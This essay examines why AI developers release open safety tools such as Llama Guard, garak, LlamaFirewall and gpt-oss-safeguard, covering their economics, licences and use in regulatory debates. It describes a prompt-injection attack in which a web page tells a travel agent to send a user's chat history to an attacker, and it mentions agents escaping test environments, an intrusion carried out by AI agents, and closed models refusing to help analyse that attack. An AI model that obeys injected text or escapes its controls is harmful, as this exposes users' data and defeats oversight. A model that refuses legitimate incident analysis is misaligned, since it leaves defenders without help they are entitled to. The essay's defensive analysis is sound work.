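# Open AI safety tools as public goods, marketing or safety-washing

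## What developers release, and two explanations of why

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also give away software meant to make AI systems safer. Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and Tencent have done so, mostly under licences that allow commercial use. The software includes models that screen text for harmful content, programs that probe a system for weaknesses, and controls on what an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line) may do. This software and the datasets and tests that developers publish for the same purpose are called safety tooling.

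Critics and defenders disagree about why companies release these tools. Critics say the releases mainly promote the developer by helping it sell other products, improve its reputation or strengthen its position against regulation. Defenders say they provide protection that smaller organisations need and could not build themselves.

The tools are mostly meant for deployers, which are organisations that build a product or service on an AI model, whether their own or someone else's. A bank with a chatbot on its website is a deployer, and so is Meta when it runs its own assistant. Many of the tools are themselves AI models with open weights. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it acquires in training. They are open if anyone may download and run them, whatever the licence and even if the developer doesn't publish the training data.

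### How a safeguard model works

A safeguard model, or guard model, is a second model that a deployer can run alongside the main one to block certain requests or answers. It classifies whether a prompt or an output breaks a stated policy. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is an early and well-documented example.

According to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), each request to the model has four parts. The first is a numbered list of harm categories, with a plain description of what is and is not acceptable under each. The second is an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI's reply. The third and fourth are the conversation itself and the required format of the answer. Llama Guard responds with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the categories that the text violates. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger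 in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, with the code for criminal planning.

Llama Guard's verdict has no effect unless the deployer's own code acts on it, for example by withholding the reply or passing the conversation to a human. The code can also use the probability that Llama Guard assigns to its first word as a score, and the deployer decides how high the score must be for the code to act. A low cut-off catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Two deployers with identical copies of the model can therefore end up with quite different protection.

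Llama Guard came with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Deployers can replace these categories in the request without retraining the model. Meta's in-house red team (people who attack a system to find its flaws) labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs, three quarters of which went into training. Coverage is uneven, with nearly 4,000 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm.

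Inan and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect classifier scores 1. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. That comparison favors Llama Guard, since the test used the categories and labels it had trained on. On OpenAI's dataset, it scored slightly lower than OpenAI's service, 0.847 against 0.856. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations that none of the compared systems had trained on, it scored 0.626 against 0.588. Of the three results, this is probably the best guide to how it would perform in somebody else's product. Inan and colleagues also note that all of the fine-tuning data is in English and that an attacker might manipulate the safeguard model itself.

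Later models keep the scheme and loosen the categories. With Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral presented in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the deployer writes the policy as a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The model computes a raw value for each answer, $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$, and turns the two into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

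Mistral's safeguard model Shieldstral runs on one graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Its model card, *Shieldstral 1.0*, compares it with other open safeguard models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia.

### Scanners and agent guardrails

Safeguard models work while a product is running, whereas a vulnerability scanner is usually run beforehand. It attacks a system on purpose and reports which attacks succeeded, leaving someone else to fix the failures. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe a scanner developed largely at Nvidia. They compare it to Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. garak sends prompts instead, up to thousands in a run, and each of its probes tests for one weakness, such as whether the target will write malware or recommend a software package that does not exist. Detectors then judge the replies.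 Some search for a telltale phrase, while the detector for invented packages looks the name up in a public repository.

Agent guardrails monitor an AI agent and interrupt it when something goes wrong. One example is Meta's LlamaFirewall, which the company also uses in its production systems. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning agent that opens a review page where an attacker has hidden instructions to forget the trip, summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker's address. This attack is called prompt injection. The model should treat the page only as material to read, but it may obey the instructions. The tool first runs a small classifier over the page and drops the page if the wording resembles a known attack. If the classifier misses it, a larger model that follows the agent's reasoning halts the run once the agent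 turns from planning a holiday to collecting personal data. *LlamaFirewall* describes this second component as experimental.

### Purple Llama and its missing piece

On 7 December 2023 Meta launched Llama Guard as one of two parts of Purple Llama, an umbrella project whose stated purpose, in Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), was to "level the playing field" for developers who wanted to deploy generative AI responsibly. The other part was CyberSec Eval, a set of tests that measure how often a language model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with a cyberattack. Meta promised licences permitting both research and commercial use, and named many partners, including AMD, Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia.

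Much in the same announcement also fits a less generous reading. Meta's Llama language models had passed 100 million downloads, and its Responsible Use Guide already advised their users to filter every input and output. Llama Guard provided that filter. Meta tied the cybersecurity tests to the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. A shorter version for the general public, Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, says the aim is to build trust in the developers who work with open models. Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the White House had been urging companies to do more on safety, and that critics thought the Responsible Use Guide insufficient against misuse of an open model. Joseph Spisak, a product director at Meta, told Axios that there was "no real ground truth" about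 how to evaluate such models.

A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) raised a more technical objection in *Announcing Purple Llama*. He found that the project's materials mentioned prompt injection only once, in the Responsible Use Guide, which wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. He thought the attack was far more important than either of the things CyberSec Eval measured. He suspected that Meta's researchers gave it so little attention because they had no more idea how to fix it than anyone else.

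He had a point about the gap. Llama Guard checks whether text falls into one of six harm categories, and an order to forward a chat history to a web address need not fall into any of them. The version of the Llama Guard paper dated 13 December mentions prompt injection, but as something that might defeat Llama Guard. Meta addressed the threat more fully with LlamaFirewall, nearly seventeen months after the launch. In the LlamaFirewall paper, Chennabasappa and colleagues cite Willison's earlier writing on the attack and concede that much of the field's work had gone into moderating chatbot content, at the expense of threats like this one. The delay is consistent with Meta first releasing whatever protected it from embarrassing headlines, but also with Meta releasing what it had and adding the harder part once it had something to add.

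### The two explanations at full strength

According to the public-benefit explanation, a developer releases a tool mainly to supply protection that others need and would otherwise lack. The best argument for this explanation is economic. One party can use a public good, such as street lighting, without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily exclude users from it. A safeguard model with open weights comes close to being a public good, although the processor that runs it is still an ordinary private good. One deployer's copy takes nothing from the next deployer's, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made this last point as a warning about powerful open models, adding that the developer cannot update them either, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

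Markets tend to produce too little of a public good, because people who can get it for free will not pay for it. A small deployer is unlikely to hire a red team to label 14,000 examples, and a hundred small deployers will not easily organize to share the work. A large developer that has already built the tool for its own products can release it at little extra cost. Inan and colleagues add that publishing the weights lets users adapt the model to their own needs and avoid depending on paid services with limited capacity.

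Control also matters in an emergency. When AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial closed models refused to help analyse the attack. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. That model, GLM 5.2, is general-purpose, so the episode is stronger evidence for open weights in general than for open safety tools in particular. The same reasoning applies to a filter or a scanner, though, and companies with something to sell are not alone in making it. The non-profit Linux Foundation endorses it in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), a post announcing that the foundation was joining Nvidia's alliance.

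The promotional explanation starts from the same economics. If users do not pay for the tool, the developer must justify its cost to shareholders in another way, and on this view it does so through benefits to its sales, reputation or position in policy debates. Axios observed in July 2026 that how a company earns its money helps to predict where it stands on open-weight AI: Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and stayed out of the industry's joint letter in favour of open ones. The pattern is loose, since OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models and both signed. In its announcement of the alliance, Nvidia presents free security tools and, further down the page, asks policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open frontier systems. Mistral's post about Shieldstral includes a paragraph on Forge, its platform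 for training custom models.

The strongest form of this explanation is that commercial interest determines which tools developers release, when, and with what claims, so the tools offer protection where that helps the developer and little elsewhere, and that outsiders seldom check the claims. This could be true even if the tools are useful and the engineers sincere. The catalogue of AI tools kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes Purple Llama in words taken almost entirely from Meta's launch text. That entry, OECD's *Purple Llama*, lists no use cases and carries a notice that the OECD has not vetted the tools in the catalogue.

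### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the release benefits the developer, whether it benefits others, and whether it replaces something better. The evidence for the promotional explanation concerns the first question, and the evidence for the public-benefit explanation concerns the second. Answering yes to either of these questions does not settle the other.

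Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026. One part, OpenShell, confines an AI agent to a sandbox and controls which files and networks it can reach. OpenShell is free under a permissive licence and runs on other makers' processors, but the companion system Sentry, which monitors the agent from separate hardware, is available only on Nvidia's own servers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. A hospital that runs an agent on Intel machines could use OpenShell to gain a sandbox for free. If it later wanted the independent monitoring too, it would have to buy from Nvidia, so the free release would have benefited both the hospital and Nvidia.

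So profit for the developer cannot be what makes a release objectionable. To accuse a company of safety-washing, a word modelled on "greenwashing", is to say that it makes its work seem to contribute more to safety than it does. The charge can rest on overstated claims, which one can check against the tool. AI-Infra-Guard, a free scanner from Tencent's security laboratory, looks for malicious add-ons to AI agents, among other things, and wrongly flags between 1.2 and 18.7 per cent of harmless ones, depending on the model that does the judging. The team told Help Net Security (*AI-Infra-Guard*, 2026) that its defence against prompt injection was "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". Tencent may well gain customers from the scanner, but a company that describes its work this way is not safety-washing. Meta's Purple Llama falls somewhere in between. The individual claims were modest, and Meta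 called the release a first step, but "open trust and safety" was a broad title for a content filter and two kinds of cybersecurity test. Willison's complaint is essentially about that mismatch and would stand whatever Meta's motives were.

The charge can also rest on the third question, whether a release takes the place of a binding rule or of other safety work that would have done more. This is much harder to establish because it requires a view of what would have happened without the release. If Willison guessed right and nobody at Meta knew how to stop prompt injection in 2023, then Llama Guard did not displace a solution to it. Displacing a rule would be more serious. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Nvidia's platform arrived after reports of agents escaping their test environments had started a debate about slowing down agent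 development. Meta has cited Llama Guard in its filings to policymakers. If a free tool leads officials to drop a requirement they would otherwise have imposed, the public avoids the harm the tool prevents but suffers the harm the requirement would have prevented. People can still end up less safe, even if the tool works exactly as described.

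## How a free safety tool can bring business to its developer

A developer that gives away a safety tool can earn the money back by selling something else. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky used this reasoning to explain why large companies were paying people to write free software. Complements are products that people usually buy together, such as cars and petrol. When a product becomes cheaper, demand for its complements rises, so a company gains if the complements of its own product cost as little as possible. Netscape gave away its web browser in 1994, Spolsky argued, because it wanted to sell server software, and wider use of browsers would increase demand for servers.

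Spolsky counted the time it takes to set up a product and retrain staff as part of its price. Much of the price of using a language model is likewise separate from the fee. A bank that wants a chatbot on its website has to stop it from insulting customers or revealing account details. If the bank must first hire people to build a filter, it may drop the project. A free safeguard model removes part of that cost and some of the risk. Some companies that would have held back then deploy a model, and they pay for model use, cloud computing or chips. The company that released the safeguard gains business if they buy any of these from it.

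Buyers say that safety matters to them. Willison (2024) quotes a survey by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures on why organisations switch to a new language model. Security and safety came first at 46 per cent, ahead of price at 44 and performance at 42. Those gaps are too small to mean much, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, a company with a reputation for safe models. The survey also asked about switching models, so we can't tell from the answers whether a free filter has persuaded any company to start using a language model.

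### When a release pays

Suppose a release leads deployers to spend an extra amount $E$ on models and on whatever they need to run them. A share $s$ of that spending goes to the developer, which keeps a margin $m$ on each dollar. Against this stand the cost of the release, $C$, and the profit $L$ that the developer loses because some customers would have paid for the tool. The release pays if

$$s \, m \, E > C + L$$

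Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 deployers adopt a free safeguard model, and 100 of them would not have launched their product without it. Each of the 100 spends \$50,000 a year, so the new spending, $E$, is \$5 million. The developer's profit margin is 40 per cent. It spends \$600,000 on testing, documentation, legal review and support, and gives up \$300,000 in profit from customers who would have bought a filter. If all the new spending went to the developer, it would earn \$2 million, for a net gain of \$1.1 million. If only a quarter did, it would earn \$500,000, for a net loss of \$400,000. The developer breaks even if it receives 45 per cent of the new spending.

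The result depends heavily on the release cost $C$ and the lost sales $L$, and both can be small. $C$ excludes the cost of building a tool that the developer already uses itself, and $L$ is close to zero for a company that never sold filters. With \$100,000 of release costs and no lost sales, the developer in the example breaks even at a share of 5 per cent. When a release costs so little, either a faint hope of new customers or a mild wish to be helpful would justify it, and the accounts would look the same either way.

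Without any special arrangement, a developer can expect roughly its usual share of the new spending. That is enough for a company that dominates its market, as Nvidia does in AI chips, because it gains from almost anything that makes the market bigger. A company with a tenth of the market would pass nine tenths of the benefit to its competitors. To capture more than its usual share, it needs the tool to favour its own products. Spolsky's cautionary example is Sun Microsystems, which made computers and promoted Java, a system for writing programs that run on any make of computer. Java made it easier for customers to replace Sun's machines with cheaper ones.

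### What would tie a tool to its developer's products

A developer can tie a free safety tool to its business most directly through the licence, which could allow people to use a safeguard only with the developer's own models or require them to advertise its brand. Default settings are a less obvious tie. If the tool's sample code calls the developer's paid model, a busy engineer may well keep using that model. A developer could also train a safeguard on the typical mistakes of its own model family, so that the safeguard misses more when it screens another company's model. It can also optimise the software for its own hardware or, as Nvidia did with its agent monitor Sentry, offer part of the system only on that hardware.

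Most large developers build their safeguards from their own models. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists the origins of the safeguard models it covers. Meta built five versions of Llama Guard on its Llama models, Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma, and Alibaba built Qwen3Guard on Qwen. Nvidia, which earns its money from chips, instead built NemotronGuard on Meta's Llama 3.1.

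A safeguard model can judge text from any model, so this common descent ties its users to the developer's other models less than it seems to. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, the company's 2025 safeguard model, as designed to work with the Llama 4 line. It shares those models' tokenizer, which cuts text into units, and their image encoder. A company that already runs Llama 4 will probably find it convenient to install. But a company that uses Anthropic's Claude can also send Claude's answers to Llama Guard 4, and Meta earns nothing from that company's use of Claude.

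### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's October 2025 release shows how loosely a free safety tool can be connected to its developer's business. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight safeguard models that the company fine-tuned from gpt-oss, its free general-purpose models. The larger has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion at a time and fits on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. The smaller has 21 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion at a time and answers faster, according to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

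The deployer writes a policy in ordinary prose and sends it to gpt-oss-safeguard with the text to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns its verdict and reasoning to the deployer. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. With an older kind of classifier, the forum would have to collect and label thousands of posts, then train a model on them. The classifier would not be given the policy itself. If the forum changed its rules, it would have to train the classifier again, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard it can edit the written policy.

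OpenAI had developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that model by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts on labelling tasks. Safety Reasoner now checks the output of several OpenAI products, and in some recent launches the company devoted up to 16 per cent of its total computing power to safety reasoning. OpenAI had therefore already paid much of the expense before it decided to release anything, and $C$ was probably low by its standards.

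In OpenAI's own tests, the models did well for their size. Both beat gpt-5-thinking, a much stronger general model, on a test that counted an answer as correct only if the model applied several policies to the same text without a mistake. They scored marginally below gpt-5-thinking on ToxicChat, the collection of real conversations on which Meta had tested the first Llama Guard. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Internally, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first to decide which content needs the slower check. A deployer with no labelled data therefore has the most to gain, though it will still have to pay for the processors.

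Under the Apache 2.0 licence anyone may use, change and redistribute the gpt-oss-safeguard models, and the model card gives instructions for running them with other organisations' software, so users do not have to run them through OpenAI. However, the card recommends OpenAI's gpt-oss models for purposes other than safety, and it warns that the safeguard models work properly only with harmony, OpenAI's format for laying out a conversation. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the models are also compatible with the Responses API, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. A team that has learned these conventions on a free model might find it slightly easier to move to a paid OpenAI model later.

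Deployers' use of the harmony format would bring OpenAI little business on its own. The gpt-oss models that use the format are also free, and harmony only determines how deployers format their input to the safeguard, so they can still use the safeguard to screen other developers' models.

OpenAI's later conduct also suggests that it was not intent on locking users in. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), it published ready-made policies on matters such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. It had written them for gpt-oss-safeguard but noted that they also work with "other reasoning models".

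### The rivalry with Anthropic

If OpenAI had a commercial reason, it more likely concerned a competitor. In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that some people suspected OpenAI of wanting to reduce Anthropic's advantage with businesses, which had adopted its Claude models partly because they thought the models had stronger guardrails. These guardrails include Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", small models that check a larger model's output against written rules. By giving away something similar, OpenAI might win over some of those customers and look like a leader in safety. Nolan doesn't name anyone who holds this suspicion, and OpenAI's representatives only referred her to the company's announcement and technical report.

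Nolan cites market shares for large language models in business to show what was at stake. Anthropic had 32 per cent and OpenAI 25, while in coding Anthropic had 42 and OpenAI 21. The figures come from a Menlo Ventures (2025) report that lists Anthropic as one of the firm's investments. Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies in the summer of 2025 and measured how much of their AI work ran on each model, not how much they spent.

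Another investor's survey put OpenAI ahead. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report a survey of executives at 100 very large companies for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. OpenAI's models were in production at 78 per cent of the companies and Anthropic's at 44 per cent, and OpenAI received about 56 per cent of the spending. Both surveys could be accurate, since Wang and colleagues left out start-ups and counted different things, but each investor found the company it had invested in ahead. Both surveys also found that Anthropic was gaining quickly, which is all Nolan's account requires.

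The main objection to this account is that gpt-oss-safeguard can screen any vendor's model. A company that uses Claude can add OpenAI's free filter without paying OpenAI anything. Companies often mix models like this, and 81 per cent of those that Wang and colleagues surveyed were using or testing three or more model families. For them, a filter that works with every model is worth more than one tied to a single vendor.

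A neutral tool could still hurt Anthropic. If customers pay for Claude because it comes with good guardrails, making good guardrails free for every model gives them one less reason to choose it. Gwern's *Laws of Tech* describes many puzzling ventures by large technology companies as similar attempts to turn another company's product into a cheap commodity. But Google, Meta and every other competitor of OpenAI would benefit too.

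It is doubtful that many customers would switch vendors in any case. In Menlo's 2025 survey, only 11 per cent of respondents had switched in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. Menlo concluded that performance drove their choices, and a free filter does not improve performance. The filter might help OpenAI more with companies that are adding another model than with companies that are replacing one.

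The motive Nolan describes is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that it would make sense. Spolsky acknowledged the same weakness in his own argument. He thought Netscape's managers had more likely just gone along with their programmers, who "only coincidentally" came up with a plan that suited the company's strategy.

### What the licences ask in return

Meta asks for more than OpenAI does. The terms for Llama Guard 4 appear at the top of its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* adds a restriction for Europe.

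| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | Llama 4 Community License, with an acceptable use policy |
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users at the release of Llama 4 | No special condition | Need Meta's permission |
| Products that contain the model | No duty to advertise | Must display "Built with Llama" |
| Published models trained on its output | Any name | Name must begin with "Llama" |
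| Companies based in the European Union | No special condition | No rights to Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text |

OpenAI's choice of a permissive licence is the usual one. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4 per cent of the top 500 models have permissive licences, and Apache 2.0 is the most common of these. Meta, by contrast, describes its own terms as "a bespoke commercial license" in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

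Two of Meta's licence conditions are promotional. Anyone who offers a product containing Llama Guard 4 must advertise Llama, and all goodwill from the use of the name belongs to Meta. Nvidia, which hosts a copy for customers to try, includes "Built with Llama" in the terms. But other companies can earn money from the model. DeepInfra, a hosting company, charges \$0.18 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that it runs through *Llama Guard 4 12B*, and the royalty-free licence gives Meta no claim to a share.

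As Meta explains the naming rule, it can apply even to a model that contains no part of Llama. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian company Quickium used the earlier Llama Guard 3 to label some 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller classifiers on the labels. One of these, built from a model in Alibaba's Qwen family, caught 70.8 per cent of the harmful prompts in the paper's test, against 73.6 per cent for Llama Guard 3. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms and ran on an ordinary desktop processor. On that reading of the rule, Quickium would have to begin the classifier's name with "Llama" if it distributed it.

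The Llama 2 licence was stricter and barred users from using the model to improve any other large language model (Fortune, 2023). With Llama 3.1, Meta lifted that ban and instead required the improved models to carry the Llama name. The ban had protected Meta from competitors, who can now benefit from Llama as long as they advertise it. That advertising may be losing value, since Meta's developer website now lists its newer Muse models ahead of Llama.

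Not every licence condition helps Meta's business. The European restriction appears to cover Llama Guard 4 because the model handles images. A bank in Frankfurt could not install it, though the bank's customers could use an American product that contains it. Meta loses potential users and gains no obvious business. The restriction also makes Llama Guard 4 less of a public good than its open weights suggest, because the licence can exclude people who are technically able to use the model.

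Meta's licence conditions have not kept users away from Llama Guard 4. Hugging Face counted about 155,000 downloads of it in one month of mid-2026, compared with about 5,600 of gpt-oss-safeguard, which has a permissive licence. The comparison favours Meta because its model is far smaller and cheaper to run, and downloads can outnumber users because one user may download a model many times. Still, a permissive licence evidently does not make a safeguard popular by itself.

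### A free edition that leads to a paid one

A developer can also earn money from the tool itself, by giving away one edition and selling a better one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, does this with a vulnerability scanner from its AI security team, 0DIN. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the team built the scanner on Nvidia's garak, adding a graphical interface, scheduled scans, comparisons between models and reports for managers. It released the scanner under Apache 2.0.

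The free edition includes 179 community probes covering 35 families of weakness, and six probes from Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for new ways to manipulate AI systems. The managed Enterprise edition gives customers nearly 500 probes from that programme before the techniques become public. Mozilla also offers companies a free assessment that measures how often attacks on their system succeed and compares the result with leading models. A poor result gives a company a reason to consider the Enterprise edition.

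Mozilla keeps $L$ low by holding back early warning, which is what customers are most likely to pay for. The free probes still have value, because old attacks work on unrepaired systems. But the arrangement gives Mozilla a reason to publish new probes slowly. Security is also a good reason for delay, since a published attack helps criminals until the makers of the affected models have fixed the flaw. Mozilla has promised to keep adding probes to the free library as researchers discover and disclose new weaknesses, but has not said how soon. If the gap between a repair and the release of the matching probe grew, commercial interest would be a likelier cause than security.

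The scanner works on any vendor's model, so Mozilla has no need to favour one. The scanner is tied to Mozilla's own supply of new attacks, which a competitor cannot copy from the free code. Nvidia receives no licence fee when another organisation sells a product containing the garak code, but it may gain a little if better-tested AI systems lead companies to buy more chips. A small company without a red team can run 185 probes against its chatbot, paying only for the computing time.

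## How releases are used in arguments about regulation

A company that faces a proposed rule can also point to its free safety tool and argue that the rule is unnecessary. Critics call this deflecting scrutiny.

A release helps a company avoid regulation only if the company, or a group that speaks for it, cites its tools against a rule, officials accept the argument, and they weaken or drop the rule as a result. It is usually easy to find out from public filings whether a company cited its tools. Only the officials' own reasons can show whether they accepted the argument, and even then they may have had other grounds that would have led them to the same decision.

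### Meta's filing to NTIA

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for, among other things, a study of powerful models with widely available weights. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. In February 2024 NTIA published a long list of questions and received 332 comments in response.

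Meta answered in March 2024 with a 48-page filing, in which it asked the government to minimise restrictions on open models and hold off on binding law for the time being. On the third page it named Llama Guard as an example of the safeguards it had released, which, "when combined with our models, increase safety at the system level". It also presented Purple Llama, the project that includes Llama Guard, as a major step towards common safety tools, and said it believed its cybersecurity tests were the most extensive to date.

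Meta used Llama Guard and Purple Llama as an example, but it could have made nearly all of its argument without them. Most of its filing concerns competition, scientific research, American leadership over rival countries, and the security benefits of letting outsiders inspect a model. None of the filing's seven recommendations mentions a safety tool.

Meta did cite its safety tools in one answer to NTIA, which had asked whether a developer could regain control of weights that were already widely available. Meta replied that it knew of no technical method that determined and well-resourced people could not overcome. For this reason, it said, it assessed models before release and drew on the open-source community to find risks afterwards, which helped it improve later models and tools like Purple Llama that developers could build into their own systems. Meta was candid about the lack of control,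 but the rest of its answer did not address NTIA's question, which covered people who might misuse downloaded weights. Purple Llama is useful to developers who want to avoid harm.

### Careless and deliberate misuse

A safeguard model protects people only where the deployer runs it. Suppose a clinic and a gang of fraudsters download the same open-weight model. The clinic is building a chatbot for patients and installs Llama Guard, which catches some dangerous replies about self-harm that the clinic would otherwise have missed. The fraudsters want the model to write convincing messages to pensioners, so they have no reason to install a filter, however accurate it is. People who hold a model's weights can also remove protections that the developer built into the model, as Meta acknowledged in its filing.

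Safeguards can still stop some deliberate misuse. If a patient tries to get a clinic's chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, Llama Guard may stop him, because the clinic, not the patient, controls the filter. A free tool does nothing if the people running the model intend the harm, but it is a good remedy if they want to prevent it and have overlooked the danger or lacked the money to deal with it.

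NTIA made a similar distinction in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that followed the consultation. Writing about security flaws in applications, the agency said that harms the deployer does not want are easier to prevent than harms the deployer causes on purpose.

Many of the dangers NTIA examined involved deliberate misuse, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation campaigns. It also considered chatbots that give wrong information by mistake, and discrimination in lending and health care, which can easily arise in organisations that mean no harm. A free tool could in principle help with these, but none of Llama Guard's six categories at the time covered factual errors or unfair decisions about loans. Meta offered protection against certain kinds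 of harmful text in products whose owners wanted to avoid it, which is useful but addresses only a small part of what NTIA was asking about.

Meta was also less confident about this kind of filter when discussing closed models. It acknowledged that their providers could screen prompts for attempts to extract personal information, but added that such techniques "have yet to be made resilient to repeated attacks or jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Meta did not repeat this warning when it described its own tool, Llama Guard, which also screens prompts.

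### When citing a tool is fair

A company that cites real tools in a consultation is giving officials legitimate evidence. NTIA had asked which tests could help determine the risks of open weights, whether effective safeguards existed and what the prospects were for better ones. A developer that had released a safeguard but didn't mention it would have given a less complete answer. Officials considering a rule need to estimate how much harm would occur without it, and good free tools lower that estimate. The consultation was also public, so anyone who thought Meta had exaggerated could reply.

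This defence works as long as the company is clear about how much of the problem the tool addresses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction on open weights would prevent 100 harmful incidents a year. Of these, 80 are deliberate misuse by people running their own copies of a model, and 20 are accidents in the products of well-meaning deployers. If the deployers responsible for ten of those accidents adopt a free filter that catches 70 per cent of them, the filter prevents seven incidents. The company can fairly tell officials about those seven, but it would mislead them if it let them think the filter had dealt with most of the 100.

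By that standard, Meta's general description of Llama Guard was fair. Meta said the tool made systems safer when used with its models, which is what a filter is supposed to do. Its answer about regaining control of released weights was weaker, because it offered Purple Llama, which could not solve that problem. But Meta had just admitted that nobody could solve it, so an official who read the whole answer would have learned the most important fact.

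### What NTIA relied on

According to its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised the government on 30 July 2024 to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict those then available. Meta had wanted roughly this result, so it matters how NTIA reached it.

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. It compared them with closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open models already released. If a criminal could get the same help from a search engine, that help did not count against open models. On this basis, NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It thought that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than they could already find online. A ban would also have made it harder for researchers and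 regulators to gather the missing evidence.

The body of the report never names Llama Guard or Purple Llama. It mentions Meta's Llama 2 model several times, once saying that it may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. NTIA came closest to the argument about safety tools when it noted that people who adapt an open model for one purpose can give it more precise safeguards. For example, the maker of an online therapy chatbot could add filters for harmful mental-health content that a general-purpose developer might not think of. NTIA listed this as one benefit among many, and warned elsewhere that anyone with direct access to the weights could remove content filters. It accepted that safeguards help deployers who want to use them, but did not treat them as a solution to deliberate misuse.

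Meta may have influenced NTIA in other ways. It had urged the agency to look at marginal risk, and the agency did, but NTIA noted that commenters generally agreed on this approach, so Meta's influence is hard to isolate. Meta also thought it was too early to require particular tests, while NTIA wanted the government to standardise audits and, where appropriate, require them. NTIA considered but rejected leaving the matter to the industry, and it kept open the option of restricting some future models.

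Support for open models also came from outside the companies that release them. New America's Open Technology Institute, a think-tank programme that works for fair access to digital technology, welcomed the report in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). NTIA could well have given the same advice without Purple Llama. Meta cited its tools, but there is little sign that officials relied on them and none that the tools changed the result.

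### The fight over California's SB 1047

In the same year, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The AI Alliance, which Meta had founded with IBM to promote open AI development, was among the bill's opponents. It is separate from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched two years later.

The association's main objections concerned developers' control over released models. According to the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the bill covered models trained with around $10^{26}$ computing operations, or with similar performance, and required their developers to be able to shut down every copy, including versions modified by others. A developer cannot do this once somebody has downloaded the weights. The bill offered an exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, but a model would not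 qualify if outside experts could give it such a capability through further training. The association argued that few models, if any, would be exempt.

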